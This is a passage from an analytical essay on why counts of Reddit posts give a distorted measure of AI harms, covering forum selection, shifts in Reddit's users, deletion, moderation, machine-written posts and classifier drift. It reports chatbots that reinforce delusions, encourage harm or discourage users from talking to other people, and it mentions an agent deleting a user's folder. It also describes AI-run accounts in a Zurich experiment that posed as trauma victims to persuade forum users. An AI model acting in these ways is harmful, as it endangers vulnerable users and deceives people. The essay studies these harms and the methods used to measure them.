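In a hypothetical set of 2,000 forums, 10% of posts describe an AI harm in the long run. In each two-month period, half of the forums, chosen anew at random, are at 8% and the other half are at 12%. A researcher who picks the 1,000 forums with the highest shares in May and June 2026 will find a share of 12% for those months and an average of 10% in every earlier period. The share in the chosen forums appears to rise by a fifth, though the share across all 2,000 has not changed. The rise in this example comes entirely in the last period. Real forums tend to stay on a subject for months,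 which would make the rise look like a steady climb.

Chance alone can cause swings of this size in small forums. If a forum's true share stays at 10%, a sample of 60 posts has about a one-in-seven chance of showing 15% or more.

New and dead forums can also make reported harm appear to rise over time. A subreddit that opened in February 2026 for users of a new agent may add a lot to the figures for 2026 but adds nothing to those for 2025. A forum for a chatbot that shut down in 2025 would probably have gone quiet by May 2026, so the study would leave it out, however many complaints it once held.

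Some of the growth in posts about agents is surely real, since few people could complain about a runaway agent before companies sold agents that act on their own. But that growth comes at least partly from a larger number of users. In the formula from the first section, N rose, while h, the share of users who suffer the harm, could have risen or fallen. An agent that fails half as often but has four times as many users will still cause twice as many failures. The number of failures may be what matters to a hospital or a security team, but it doesn't show whether agents are getting safer.

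Rowe and colleagues show each series both as a number of posts and as a share of all AI harm posts, but the share can rise just because other complaints become rarer. If posts about agents stay at 1,000 a month while all AI harm posts fall from 20,000 to 10,000, the share doubles from 5% to 10%. GFT divided flu searches by all searches. The equivalent here would be to divide each monthly count by all Reddit posts that month, or at least by all the posts collected from the 1,000 forums.

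The researchers have already run a version of their filter on a sample from all active subreddits for May and June 2026. They could run a better test by using the same filter on a similar sample for May and June 2025, which would show whether AI harm posts had become a larger share of Reddit without requiring them to choose forums in advance. At the study's prices, filtering a million posts costs about $460.

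Another solution is to choose forums regardless of how much they discuss AI. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) studies how people with mental health problems write about AI in 47 subreddits, chosen using a list of psychiatric diagnoses, with some general mental health forums added. A depression forum was included whether or not its members had recently been discussing chatbots. The posts run from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to August 2025.

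### Months or days

Rowe and colleagues write that their method "compresses harm-detection timelines from months to days". Their main evidence is that posts about withdrawn chatbots rose within days of each withdrawal. A fast warning requires users to post quickly, as they did here, but this evidence does not show how quickly a monitor would have noticed the posts.

Rowe and colleagues used an August 2026 version of the model on data that ended in June, and they derived their categories from all 18 months of posts. A new kind of harm would have no category in its first week, so posts about it would be filed under "psychological distress" or "other" until somebody rebuilt the list. Somebody would then have to decide that 50 posts were a signal and not noise. The comparison also favours the method because incident databases and expert taxonomies, the alternatives it was compared with, are slow.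 News reporters and the company's own support staff might have heard the same complaints in the same week.

The test of the Twitter flu system of 2012–13 was harder because its builders trained it on earlier winters and ran it through a new one. An equivalent trial for Reddit posts about AI harm would set the filter and the alarm rule in advance, run both every week for a year, and record false alarms as well as hits. Since the method is cheap, the main expense would be the people who check the alarms.

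Rowe and colleagues answer much of this by treating the posts as partial traces of harm and the method as a way to find subjects that deserve closer study by other means. That is a good defense of using the method to find new harms. It is a weaker defense of the trends, because saying that a harm is growing is a claim about quantity.

These studies also leave open whether users' anxieties are reliable early signs of actual harm. The question affects many posts, since half of those about psychological distress concern anxiety about AI and the future, such as fear of losing a career. Such posts might precede job losses, because workers see changes coming before they show up in statistics, but they might equally be reactions to the news. Finding out would require comparing the dates of the posts with those of later layoffs in the same occupations.

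### Smaller counts of dependency and job loss

For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 in two forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. With help from language models, they developed 14 themes and gave each post one main theme. They grouped the themes into five broader types of experience. The largest group, which they call self-regulation difficulties, covers addiction, relapse, coping and damage to mental health.

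The paper reports that this group accounts for 38.57% of all posts, but that is its share of the 1,185 posts counted in the paper's table, which are less than half the sample. The group's 457 posts would be 19% of the full 2,428. It is unclear what happened to the other 1,243 posts.

Even the correct percentage would mean little, because it depends on which forums were studied. One of the two forums is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so the share of posts about addiction largely reflects how many posts each forum contributed. The individual accounts are more informative. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot and said that keeping to one companion had deepened the attachment. Others described failing at work or in their studies after handing in AI-generated text that contained fabrications. Zhu and colleagues did not check the posts against any outside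 record, and they warn that they can't tell whether AI caused the distress, helped people cope with it or made an existing problem worse.

Princeton University's *ECHO* looked for effects on work. The researchers studied 20 subreddits for creative workers, for professionals such as lawyers, nurses and software engineers, and for teachers. The subreddits contained more than 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from December 2022 to July 2024. With help from a language model, the researchers extracted 3,137 anecdotes about AI and sorted them into lost work, changes of career, and work made easier by AI. Lost work made up 63% of the anecdotes from creative workers, 40% of those from the other professionals and 14% of those from teachers.

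Unlike most studies of AI harm, the design separates anecdotes from opinions and media reports, which removes much of the attention effect, and it records good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a news story doubled the number of posts about AI, the mix of lost work and easier work might change much less than the total. Still, Princeton University reports no comparison with employment figures, and the differences between occupations may partly be differences in what people post about. Illustrators who leave the trade may also leave the artists' forum, so their later troubles would not be counted. In a 2024 European Union consultation, the researchers used the anecdotes to argue that rules for general-purpose AI should take account of risks to workers, which only required showing that such cases exist.

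### Companion chatbots

Studies of companion chatbots have gone further in trying to separate harm from talk about it. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", referring to the companion app Replika. They compared everything these users posted on Reddit in the year before they first appeared in a Replika forum with what they posted in the year after. They also matched them with users of other chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who had not posted about AI assistants, based on how much they posted, the words they used and earlier signs of distress. After matching, 1,984 of the Replika users remained.

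Classifiers then estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress. Among the Replika users, the share of posts expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more than in the three comparison groups. The share expressing loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points more.

This is a much stronger design than a count of complaints, because it doesn't depend on anyone blaming Replika. A news story about the dangers of AI companions would not by itself make someone write about loneliness. But the study measured language, and its result could arise in at least two ways without any harm from the app. First, in the second year these users presumably wrote some of their posts in Replika forums, where companionship and loneliness are natural subjects, and scores from classifiers trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch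 may reflect the subject as well as the writer's state. Second, people may take up a companion when their lives are getting worse, and matching users on their past can't remove a change that begins just as they join. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, and many had started during a period of loneliness or when they could not reach other support.

The researchers could easily test for the first problem by dropping all posts in Replika forums and checking whether each person's language changed in the same way in their other Reddit posts, such as those about cooking, films or work.

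*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 disruptions to AI companions caused by changes that companies made between February 2023 and May 2026. It found that signs of distress in the products' forums rose immediately. However, the study included a change only if users lost the companion altogether or there was a documented negative reaction. The average increase therefore describes changes that upset people, and a company could not use it to predict the effect of an ordinary update.

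*Large Language Lovers* (2026) combined 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI with a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per request, and the researchers used its lists of the highest-scoring and newest posts. Users' votes therefore influenced which posts they saw, and the list of newest posts favoured the end of the period.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful outside check in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They started with 3.3 million posts from 33 subreddits, narrowed these to 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress, and read 230 closely to build a list of reasons for using chatbots, experiences with them and wishes. They then turned the list into a questionnaire for 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. They recruited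 participants through an online survey panel, so people could be included without having posted about the subject.

The survey found two fairly common reasons that were missing from the Reddit list: 27.7% of participants had not thought their problem serious enough for professional help, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's during a hospital stay. The Reddit posts had supplied most of the right questions, but a monitor built only on them would have missed these two reasons.

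The survey also found that only 3.0% of participants described their conversations as often or very often harmful or destabilizing, while 74.8% described them as often or very often helpful. Yet 54.0% had encountered at least one of three chatbot behaviours that the researchers regard as likely to facilitate harm: encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging the participant from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. The figure was 90.5% among the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

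The two figures are compatible, since one measures how conversations usually felt and the other whether something ever happened. Many people evidently encounter such behaviour and still find the chatbot helpful, so they have little reason to write a complaint. The people most exposed to risky behaviour may therefore be poorly represented among AI harm posts. Varadarajan and colleagues caution that the answers rely on memory, and that their study can't show whether the chatbots made people worse or people in greater distress had different conversations.

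### Delusions

Reddit posts are an especially poor source of data on delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes a psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Someone who currently holds such a belief is unlikely to report it as a harm. A relative may report it, or the person may after recovering, perhaps months later. Rowe and colleagues took some of their first examples from a forum called r/AIPsychosisRecovery.

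The number of people who might be affected is large compared with the number of posts. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't measure harm from chatbots. Rowe and colleagues' subcategory for severe mental health crises, which also includes self-harm and covers all AI products, averages 300 posts a month. If one in 1,000 of those 560,000 people wrote a post, there would be 560 posts. A small change in the share of people who post could therefore hide a large change in how many are ill.

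Researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on anyone's decision to post. The study of delusional spirals used chat logs, so it did not rely only on users' memories of what the chatbot wrote. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) simulated users from the Reddit posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. The posts came from an archive dated April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. A language model imitated each person's style and held 34-turn conversations with three other models. During these conversations, the simulated users' language increasingly resembled posts about delusions, whereas for simulated users from other forums the resemblance stayed level or fell. The increase was much smaller when the chatbots adjusted their replies to a running score of such language.

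The simulation by Shimgekar and colleagues gives a plausible account of how a chatbot could make a delusion worse, and a company could use the setup to compare safeguards. But no real person took part in the conversations, and the researchers say their results are not clinical claims. A simulation also can't show whether delusions linked to chatbots became more common between 2025 and 2026.

### Why tone is weaker evidence than a first-person report

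Many studies of how people talk about AI use sentiment analysis or topic models. Rowe and colleagues cite examples from 2024 on ChatGPT and from 2026 on public opinion of AI, and object that these methods overlook ambiguity and context. Sentiment analysis is a reasonable way to learn how people feel about AI, but as a measure of harm it misses some harms and counts others that didn't happen.

People can describe a harm in positive words. One grieving user in the Google study began a farewell to a discontinued chatbot with "I am so grateful for this model" and thanked it for months of philosophical discussion. A program that counts positive and negative words could easily score that post as positive. It could do the same with posts by someone whose chatbot is reinforcing a delusion, since that person may be thrilled with it.

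Reddit posts about AI often express strong negative feelings about things that have not happened to the writer. Zhu and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over the posts they studied and found the most fear in those about control over AI and technical risks, and the most sadness and disgust in those about dependency. Many of the fearful posts were about human extinction or machines far more intelligent than people, and one writer was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk. A ranking by fear would put control and technical risks above addiction, although posts about addiction more often describe something the writer has been through.

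Average tone also changes when the mix of writers changes. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about AI in a month. Of these, 300 are negative, and 50 of the negative posts describe harm to the writer. The next month, an unpopular announcement by an AI company draws 500 extra critical posts. The negative share rises from 30% to 53%, while the number of first-person reports of harm stays at 50.

A first-person report is also easier to check, because the writer usually says what happened, roughly when, and with which product. A reader can ask the writer for a log, notice that four posts describe the same incident, or compare the account with a company's list of outages. Readers have no similar way to investigate a fall of 0.1 in average sentiment.

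News coverage still distorts first-person reports by making people who were harmed more willing to post, as described in the first section. But the number of people harmed limits this error. If 1,000 people were harmed and each posts at most once, there can be at most 1,000 true reports, however much coverage there is. Negative comments aren't limited in this way, because anyone who reads the news can post one.

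## How changes in Reddit and its users can create a false trend

Even a count of only true first-person reports depends on who is on Reddit to write them. The site's population has grown and changed quickly, and so have its software and rules. Any of these changes can raise or lower the count even if each person's risk of harm stays the same.

### A larger and less American site

Reddit averaged 116.0 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from a year earlier (Reddit, 2025), and 121 million in the fourth quarter (MarketBeat, 2026). Daily users kept growing in the first half of 2026, then held at 130.3 million in the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Weekly users rose from 444 million in the third quarter of 2025 to over 500 million by mid-2026, according to LongPort's *RDDT (Trans)*, a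 summary of a company earnings call.

The mix of countries has changed as well. The Desk (2025) reported 51.6 million daily users in the United States and 64.4 million elsewhere in the third quarter of 2025, so Americans made up 44%. A year later, the number of American users fell by 5% in one quarter while the number elsewhere rose by 3%. For those changes to cancel out, Americans must have made up only about 36% of daily users by then. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are rounded, but rounding can't push it above about 42%.

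Machine translation explains part of the shift. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Reddit said that it translated the site into 30 languages and that this was a major driver of new visits from outside the United States. It was also identifying the most popular interests in Australia, Brazil, Germany and France to guide its content, partnerships and marketing there, as it had done in India.

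In the United States, 26% of adults said in 2025 that they used Reddit, compared with 18% in 2021, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025). The figure was 22% in 2023 and 24% in 2024. But Pew interviewed only by phone until 2023, and it advises caution when comparing results from before and after that change. The safest reading is a rise of about four points from 2023 to 2025. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with only 15% of people with a high school education or less, so the mix of users could still change a lot.

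All these figures count visitors or people who say they use the site, and most visitors don't write anything. They show that Reddit's audience has changed, but only suggest that the people writing on Reddit have changed too.

### One harm rate, two misleading trends

Suppose 0.1% of Reddit users suffer some AI harm each month, and each user writes one post a month on some subject. In January there are a million users, and 2% of those harmed write about it. By June another million users have joined, with the same rates of harm and of writing about it. By December translation has brought in two million more, who suffer harm at the same rate. But these users are less familiar with the forums the researchers follow, and only 0.5% of those harmed post about it there.

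| | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Users harmed (0.1%) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| AI harm posts | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| AI harm posts per million posts | 20 | 20 | 12.5 |

In this example, the risk to each user stayed the same all year, and nobody changed their habits. But a researcher would wrongly conclude that AI became more than twice as harmful over the year if they looked at the count, or that it became safer if they looked at the share.

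Dividing by the total number of posts gives the right answer only when newcomers resemble the old users, as they do in June but not in December. Google Flu Trends had the same weakness because it divided by the total number of searches.

### Forums that split and move

A forum's members can also move to another forum without changing their behaviour. Suppose a general technology forum has 50 complaints a month about a chatbot, and the chatbot's users then open their own forum and post the complaints there instead. Researchers who follow only the old forum would see a false fall of 50 posts a month, while those who follow only the new one would see a false rise of the same size. Rowe and colleagues chose their forums at the end of their study period, so their study is more exposed to a false rise.

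Moving to a different forum can also change how users write. People complaining in a general forum have to name the product, but in a forum devoted to one AI companion, a user can post "she hasn't been the same since Tuesday" and other members will understand. The filter that Rowe and colleagues used excludes posts that don't explicitly mention an AI tool, so it could well reject that post.

### Search traffic, feeds and translation

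Google's suggested searches may have inflated GFT's flu estimates by changing what people typed. Several changes on Reddit could similarly distort a count of posts about AI harms, and some could lower it.

Many of Reddit's readers arrive through search engines, and that traffic has become unreliable. According to The Desk, a change to Google's algorithm made Reddit's forums less visible in 2025. Reddit (2026) described referrals from search as "choppy" in the second quarter of 2026. Search referrals fell by more than one million a week on average in October. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, suspects that the AI answers Google now puts in its search results contributed to the decline, though EconoTimes notes that the company did not measure their effect.

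Most of the lost visitors were not logged in and could not have posted, so their loss probably had little direct effect on the count. But it could plausibly have an indirect effect. Someone whose coding agent has just deleted a folder will often search for the error. If the search leads to a Reddit thread, they may join and describe what happened. If an AI answer resolves their question, they won't post. AI answers would then reduce the number of AI harm reports on Reddit without reducing the harm itself.

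PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3* describes a similar change on Reddit. In 2025 the company began combining its ordinary search with Reddit Answers, which uses AI to summarize what users have written. By the end of the year, Reddit Answers was receiving about 15 million queries a week, according to MarketBeat. Some of those queries probably replaced posts asking for help, which make up part of any collection of posts about AI harms. The change happened in the middle of the 18 months that Rowe and colleagues studied.

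Reddit's recommendations can also increase the number of posts about a harm. If Reddit shows a post about a chatbot's bad advice to many more people, some will recognize their own experience and write about it. A news story can have the same effect, but researchers can look up when it was published. They can't see how many people Reddit showed a given post to, because Reddit tailors each person's feed.

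The feed will matter more if Reddit carries out a plan it announced in October 2026. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that the company wants most people to log in and would begin with tests outside the United States. An executive said that logged-in users were about five times as engaged as others. Keen users are more likely to log in anyway, so the change should not be expected to increase posts fivefold. But it could still increase them, because readers who open an account to keep reading no longer need to create one before posting.

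Translating Reddit posts at first changes only who reads them. A German reader sees an American post in German, and the number of posts stays the same. If German readers later reply or start threads, the mix of people writing changes too, and their posts may be in German. Translation can also cause double counting, because a crawler that treats the German and English versions of a page as two pages will count one complaint twice.

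### Moderators' rules

Volunteer moderators decide what each subreddit allows. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that the number with a rule about AI had more than doubled in a year, though such rules were still uncommon. Large subreddits and those about art were most likely to have one, and support subreddits were less likely.

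Most of these rules restrict AI-generated content, especially pictures, and leave people free to complain about AI. They could raise the precision of a count by keeping out invented stories. But some moderators get tired of arguments and ban a subject outright, which first removes posts from researchers' view and then discourages people from writing them.

Some moderators gather complaints into one long thread. In 2025 the moderators of r/ClaudeAI, a forum about Anthropic's chatbot, began sending complaints about the chatbot's performance to one such thread. People could complain as much as before, but in comments instead of posts. Rowe and colleagues left out comments because their source holds only some of them, so a rule like this can suddenly leave a category with no posts to count.

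### What researchers can still collect

For years most academic studies of Reddit relied on Pushshift, an archive that Jason Baumgartner ran independently of the company. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of the interface programs use to fetch its data. It cut off Pushshift the next month and later restored its access for moderators only. In June, thousands of subreddits closed for two days or more in protest.

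The protest briefly changed what people wrote. The loss of the Pushshift archive did not directly affect what people wrote, but it had a lasting effect on research. Pushshift copied posts soon after they appeared, so it often kept text that the author later deleted. A program that fetches old posts today gets only those that are still up. If a researcher combines the two sources, the kinds of posts people tend to delete will seem to become rarer after 2023.

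Deletion can also produce an apparent rise within one source. The crawl that Rowe and colleagues used removes posts once users delete them. By the end of June 2026, users had had 17 months longer to delete posts from January 2025 than to delete the newest ones. If users delete 1% of their remaining posts each month, 84% of the older posts survive those extra 17 months, and a flat series appears to rise by 19%. This is too little to explain all the growth in the Google study, but the real deletion rate may be higher, particularly for posts about a breakdown or a humiliating mistake.

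Reddit has since narrowed access to its data. In 2024 it tightened its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers may visit, and in 2025 it restricted the Internet Archive to little more than Reddit's homepage. Lazer and colleagues had used an old copy in that archive to discover that a file of GFT estimates was mislabelled. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its data, according to Fischer. Rowe and colleagues plan to release summaries of the posts they collected, which will let outsiders check how the posts were categorised but not how they were collected.

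The move to logins could further reduce what an outside crawler can reach. Reddit had not yet decided which pages it would leave open, apart from its homepage and pages reached from a search engine or a shared link. A monitor that depends on open pages might report a fall in AI harm in 2027 just because it can read fewer forums.

### Posts that no person wrote

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a program to detect machine-written text and ran it on posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it flagged rose from 1.8% to 37.0% on Medium and from 2.1% to 39.0% on Quora, but only from 1.31% to 2.45% on Reddit.

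Nearly all of the 1.31% of posts that the program flagged in January 2022 must be false alarms, because ChatGPT did not exist and few people were posting machine-written text. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 1.2% of Reddit posts were machine-written in October 2024, assuming the program caught all of them, or about 2.3% if it caught half. Both figures are now two years old. Models have improved a great deal since, and a detector trained on the output of older models will probably miss more of the text from newer ones.

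Two per cent of posts would hardly affect the total number of AI harm posts, but could affect the count in a rare category. Rowe and colleagues collected about 317,000 posts a month, of which 2% is 6,300. If one in 50 of those contained an invented story of a mental health crisis, that would be 126 posts, while the study's category for severe crises averages only 300 a month.

A machine-written post can still be true. Someone who struggles with English, for example, may ask a chatbot to write up a real experience. Heavy users of AI are more likely to do this and are also more exposed to AI's failures, so deleting every post that looks machine-written would remove some of the people the study wants to find.

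A clearer case of organised posting came to light in April 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich had used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments over several months in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some of the accounts posed as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The experiment concerned persuasion rather than reports of harm, but it shows that invented personal stories can go undetected by attentive readers. A company could use the same method to damage the reputation of a rival's chatbot. There is no good estimate of how often anyone does this.

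### Why collecting more posts doesn't help

With 5.7 million posts, it is tempting to think that such problems average out. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) showed why they don't in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data*. For any sample, however people came to be in it,

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- f is the fraction of the population in the sample.
- σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, or how much people differ.
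- ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the answer. It is zero if the two are unrelated. A random sample keeps it very close to zero.

This is an identity, so it holds exactly and needs no assumptions. The error depends on the fraction f, and the absolute number of people in the sample does not appear in the identity.

For a Reddit-sized case, take the site's 500 million weekly users as the population and suppose that 10% of them have suffered an AI harm. The sample is the 5 million who wrote something that researchers collected, so f is 0.01 and the square root is 9.95. For a yes-or-no answer with 10% yes, σ is 0.3. Now let harmed people be twice as likely as others to be in the sample. The correlation ρ is then only 0.027, which sounds negligible, but

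0.0274 × 9.95 × 0.3 = 0.082

The sample gives a harmed share of 18.2%, but the true share is 10%. The usual formula for a random sample of 5 million would give a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, so the wrong estimate would look precise. Its actual error is about 8 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of 13 people.

Doubling the collection would not correct the estimate, which stays at 18.2% as long as harmed people remain twice as likely as others to be included. But if a news story makes harmed people more willing to write, so that they become three times as likely as others to be in the sample, the estimate rises to 25% with no change in harm.

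Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested this on real data in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. Three surveys asked American adults in early 2021 whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and the CDC's records of doses provided the true figure. One survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In May it overestimated the share with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. The smallest, by Axios and Ipsos, had about 1,000 responses a week, but it drew on a panel recruited from random addresses, and its estimates were reliable.

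At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people. It exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as the level. Hardly anyone had been vaccinated in early January, so the error must have been far below 17 points then, and it grew as the campaign went on.

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who worked on the Facebook survey, replied in *Big Data, Big Problems* (2021) that they had designed it mainly to compare places and follow changes over time, and that its size helped with both. That is a fair defence where the bias stays about the same, and a random sample of 1,000 is too small to produce estimates for a single county. Vaccination was a hard case because people who are willing to be vaccinated may well be more willing to answer surveys. AI harm posts are probably a harder case, since the harm is often why people post.

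The Facebook survey at least asked everyone it recruited its question. On Reddit, a person who says nothing about AI may not have been harmed, or may have been harmed and not mentioned it. Pew's survey of social media use also asks people directly, and it selects households at random, but this costs money. Pew mailed 18,800 households a letter with two dollar bills inside, sent more money to those that did not reply, and received 5,022 responses.

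### Defences and their limits

A fixed panel of subreddits, chosen before the period begins, prevents researchers from picking forums because they have recently filled up with complaints. But members leave over time, and the panel has no forums for products launched after the start date, where new harms are most likely to appear. Researchers can replace part of the panel each year and run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, as statistical agencies do when they change the goods in a price index. The overlap shows how far the two versions differ in level, but not whether they would have followed the same trend in earlier years.

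Following the same accounts over time protects better against changes in the mix of users, because newcomers can't affect the result. Yuan and colleagues did this in their study of Replika users. But people drop out, and those who remain after two years are unusually devoted to Reddit. This method also misses posts from the throwaway accounts that many people open to write about something embarrassing, and those posts may include some of the most serious harms. Counting authors instead of posts is simpler and reduces the influence of a few people who post often, but not of someone who runs many accounts.

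The number of daily users is a poor denominator for AI harm posts because it can change when the number of posts does not. In a letter to shareholders, Reddit warned that its daily users could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" at the end of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). If they fall by 12% because fewer readers arrive from search, and the same people write as many AI harm posts as before, the number of these posts per daily user will rise by 14%. The number of logged-in users would be a better denominator, since only they can post, but Reddit planned to stop reporting it separately in the second half of 2026.

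The total number of posts and comments is closer to what a monitor needs, but the public figures are too coarse. Reddit held more than 23 billion posts and comments in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 27 billion a year later. If the company rounds down to the nearest billion, people added between 3 and 5 billion in that year. That range is too wide to detect a 10% change in posting volume. The number of posts collected from the monitored forums, including those the filter rejects, remains the better denominator.

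Researchers could also count posts in the same forums about unrelated problems, such as lost luggage or broken phones. If those posts rise as fast as AI harm posts, the likely cause is a change in Reddit or its users. This comparison can detect changes that affect all subjects alike, such as a new login rule, but not the effect of a news story or a moderator's ban that concerns only AI.

Deletion is the easiest of these problems to correct. If a monitor counts AI harm posts exactly seven days after they appear and never revises the count, posts from every month will have had the same amount of time to be deleted. The monitor has to be running from the start, because posts that users deleted in earlier months are gone, and researchers can only estimate how many there were from how quickly new ones disappear.

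## How changing words and changing classifiers distort the count

A count of AI harm posts could drift even if the same people kept posting in the same forums under the same rules. People find new words for what has happened to them, and old words take on new meanings. The program that sorts the posts may become less accurate as the language changes, or its operators may replace it with a newer one that sorts differently.

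A gradual shift in the words people searched for may also have contributed to GFT's errors. Pu, Suprem and Alves Lima (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Rapid Epidemic Information Propagation*, attribute the errors partly to this shift but don't test it. The re-fitted flu models can't show whether they're right, because re-fitting corrects an error whatever its cause. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately leave a classifier without retraining.

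### A vaccine monitor that missed a decline

In *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, Müller and Salathé (2020) imitated a typical monitoring project, in which researchers train a classifier once and then use it for years. They collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020. Annotators labelled the writer's attitude to vaccines in 11,893 of them as positive (46%), neutral (36%) or negative (18%).

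The researchers split the labelled tweets into 13 periods of 90 days. They trained each model on 1,600 tweets from four consecutive periods, about a year in all, and tested it on other tweets from the end of that year and from every later period. Each model's training year started 90 days after the previous one's. They repeated the procedure 50 times with different random selections. They used two kinds of classifier: FastText, a simple method that represents a text by the words in it, and BERT, an early language model pretrained on a large amount of general text.

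They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each model's score is the average of its separate scores for positive, neutral and negative tweets. The FastText models started at only about 0.4 to 0.5. The oldest soon lost 5% to 10%, recovered in the autumn of 2019, and was about 20% below its starting score in early 2020, when COVID-19 changed what people said about vaccines. Most of the loss came within ten months. BERT scored higher throughout but lost about the same proportion.

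The models' scores dropped most on negative tweets and hardly changed on positive and neutral ones. Negative tweets were the smallest group, which gave the models fewer examples to learn from, and the content of these tweets also changed faster than that of positive ones. AI harm posts are also a minority, about a tenth of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, and new products keep changing what people complain about.

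The errors also changed the trend. Müller and Salathé gave each positive tweet a value of 1, each neutral one 0 and each negative one −1, and averaged them by week. A FastText model trained in August 2018 and never updated showed sentiment rising slightly until 2019 and then staying level. Models retrained every 90 days showed it falling from mid-2019 and falling further in 2020. By the end, the old model's average was 0.3 points higher, a gap equivalent to labeling 15% of all tweets positive when they were negative. A BERT model that was also never updated did better, detecting the first fall in 2019 before it began to diverge from the retrained models.

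The retrained models were also mediocre and each made its own errors, so they were not an independent check. But the hand labels are consistent with a real decline, because the three groups became more equal in size over the period, as they would if negative tweets became more common. Müller and Salathé mention an Italian study of vaccine tweets that found little benefit from retraining over five months. Drift evidently comes in bursts, so a classifier that passes a check in a quiet year may fail in a crisis.

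### Do language models age as well?

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 20 language models tested became worse at detecting hateful Reddit posts between 2017 and 2022, even though newer models have seen far more text than BERT. The F1 score of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for hateful posts and stayed at about 0.74 for other posts.

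Much of that fall probably comes from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample, rather than from ageing. F1 drops when the target category becomes rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. One small model in the test seems to have labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 sample. If GPT-4o gave a usable answer for every post, its recall was about 81% in both years, while its specificity fell from about 69% to 64%. On that assumption, the rarity of hateful posts accounts for about four fifths of the drop in F1. The paper doesn't report these figures, but they follow from its scores. In the vaccine study, the hardest category probably became more common, so rarity can't explain the loss there.

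The second experiment in *Hatevolution* isolates the effect of new words. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 Reddit sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so the right label stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so for more than 10%. Some of these changes would cancel out in a count, because a model can err in either direction. Models that did well on standard hate-speech tests were no more reliable than the others in either experiment, though there were too few models to measure this precisely.

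Very new words remain difficult for language models. In *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a test of 4,759 new Chinese expressions, the strongest model defined only 67.74% of them correctly. Older classifiers trained for a single task do worse over time, and *HALTT* (2026) cites consistent findings that hate-speech classifiers perform much worse on text from long after their training period.

### "AI psychosis", "slop" and "clanker"

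The way people talk about AI changes quickly enough to affect a count of Reddit posts. In 2025, news outlets and some psychiatrists used "AI psychosis" for delusions linked to chatbots. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the term lumps together conditions that psychiatrists usually keep apart. According to *An Echo Chamber of One*, people may already be using the term for mania without psychosis, and for emotional dependence that is closer to addiction.

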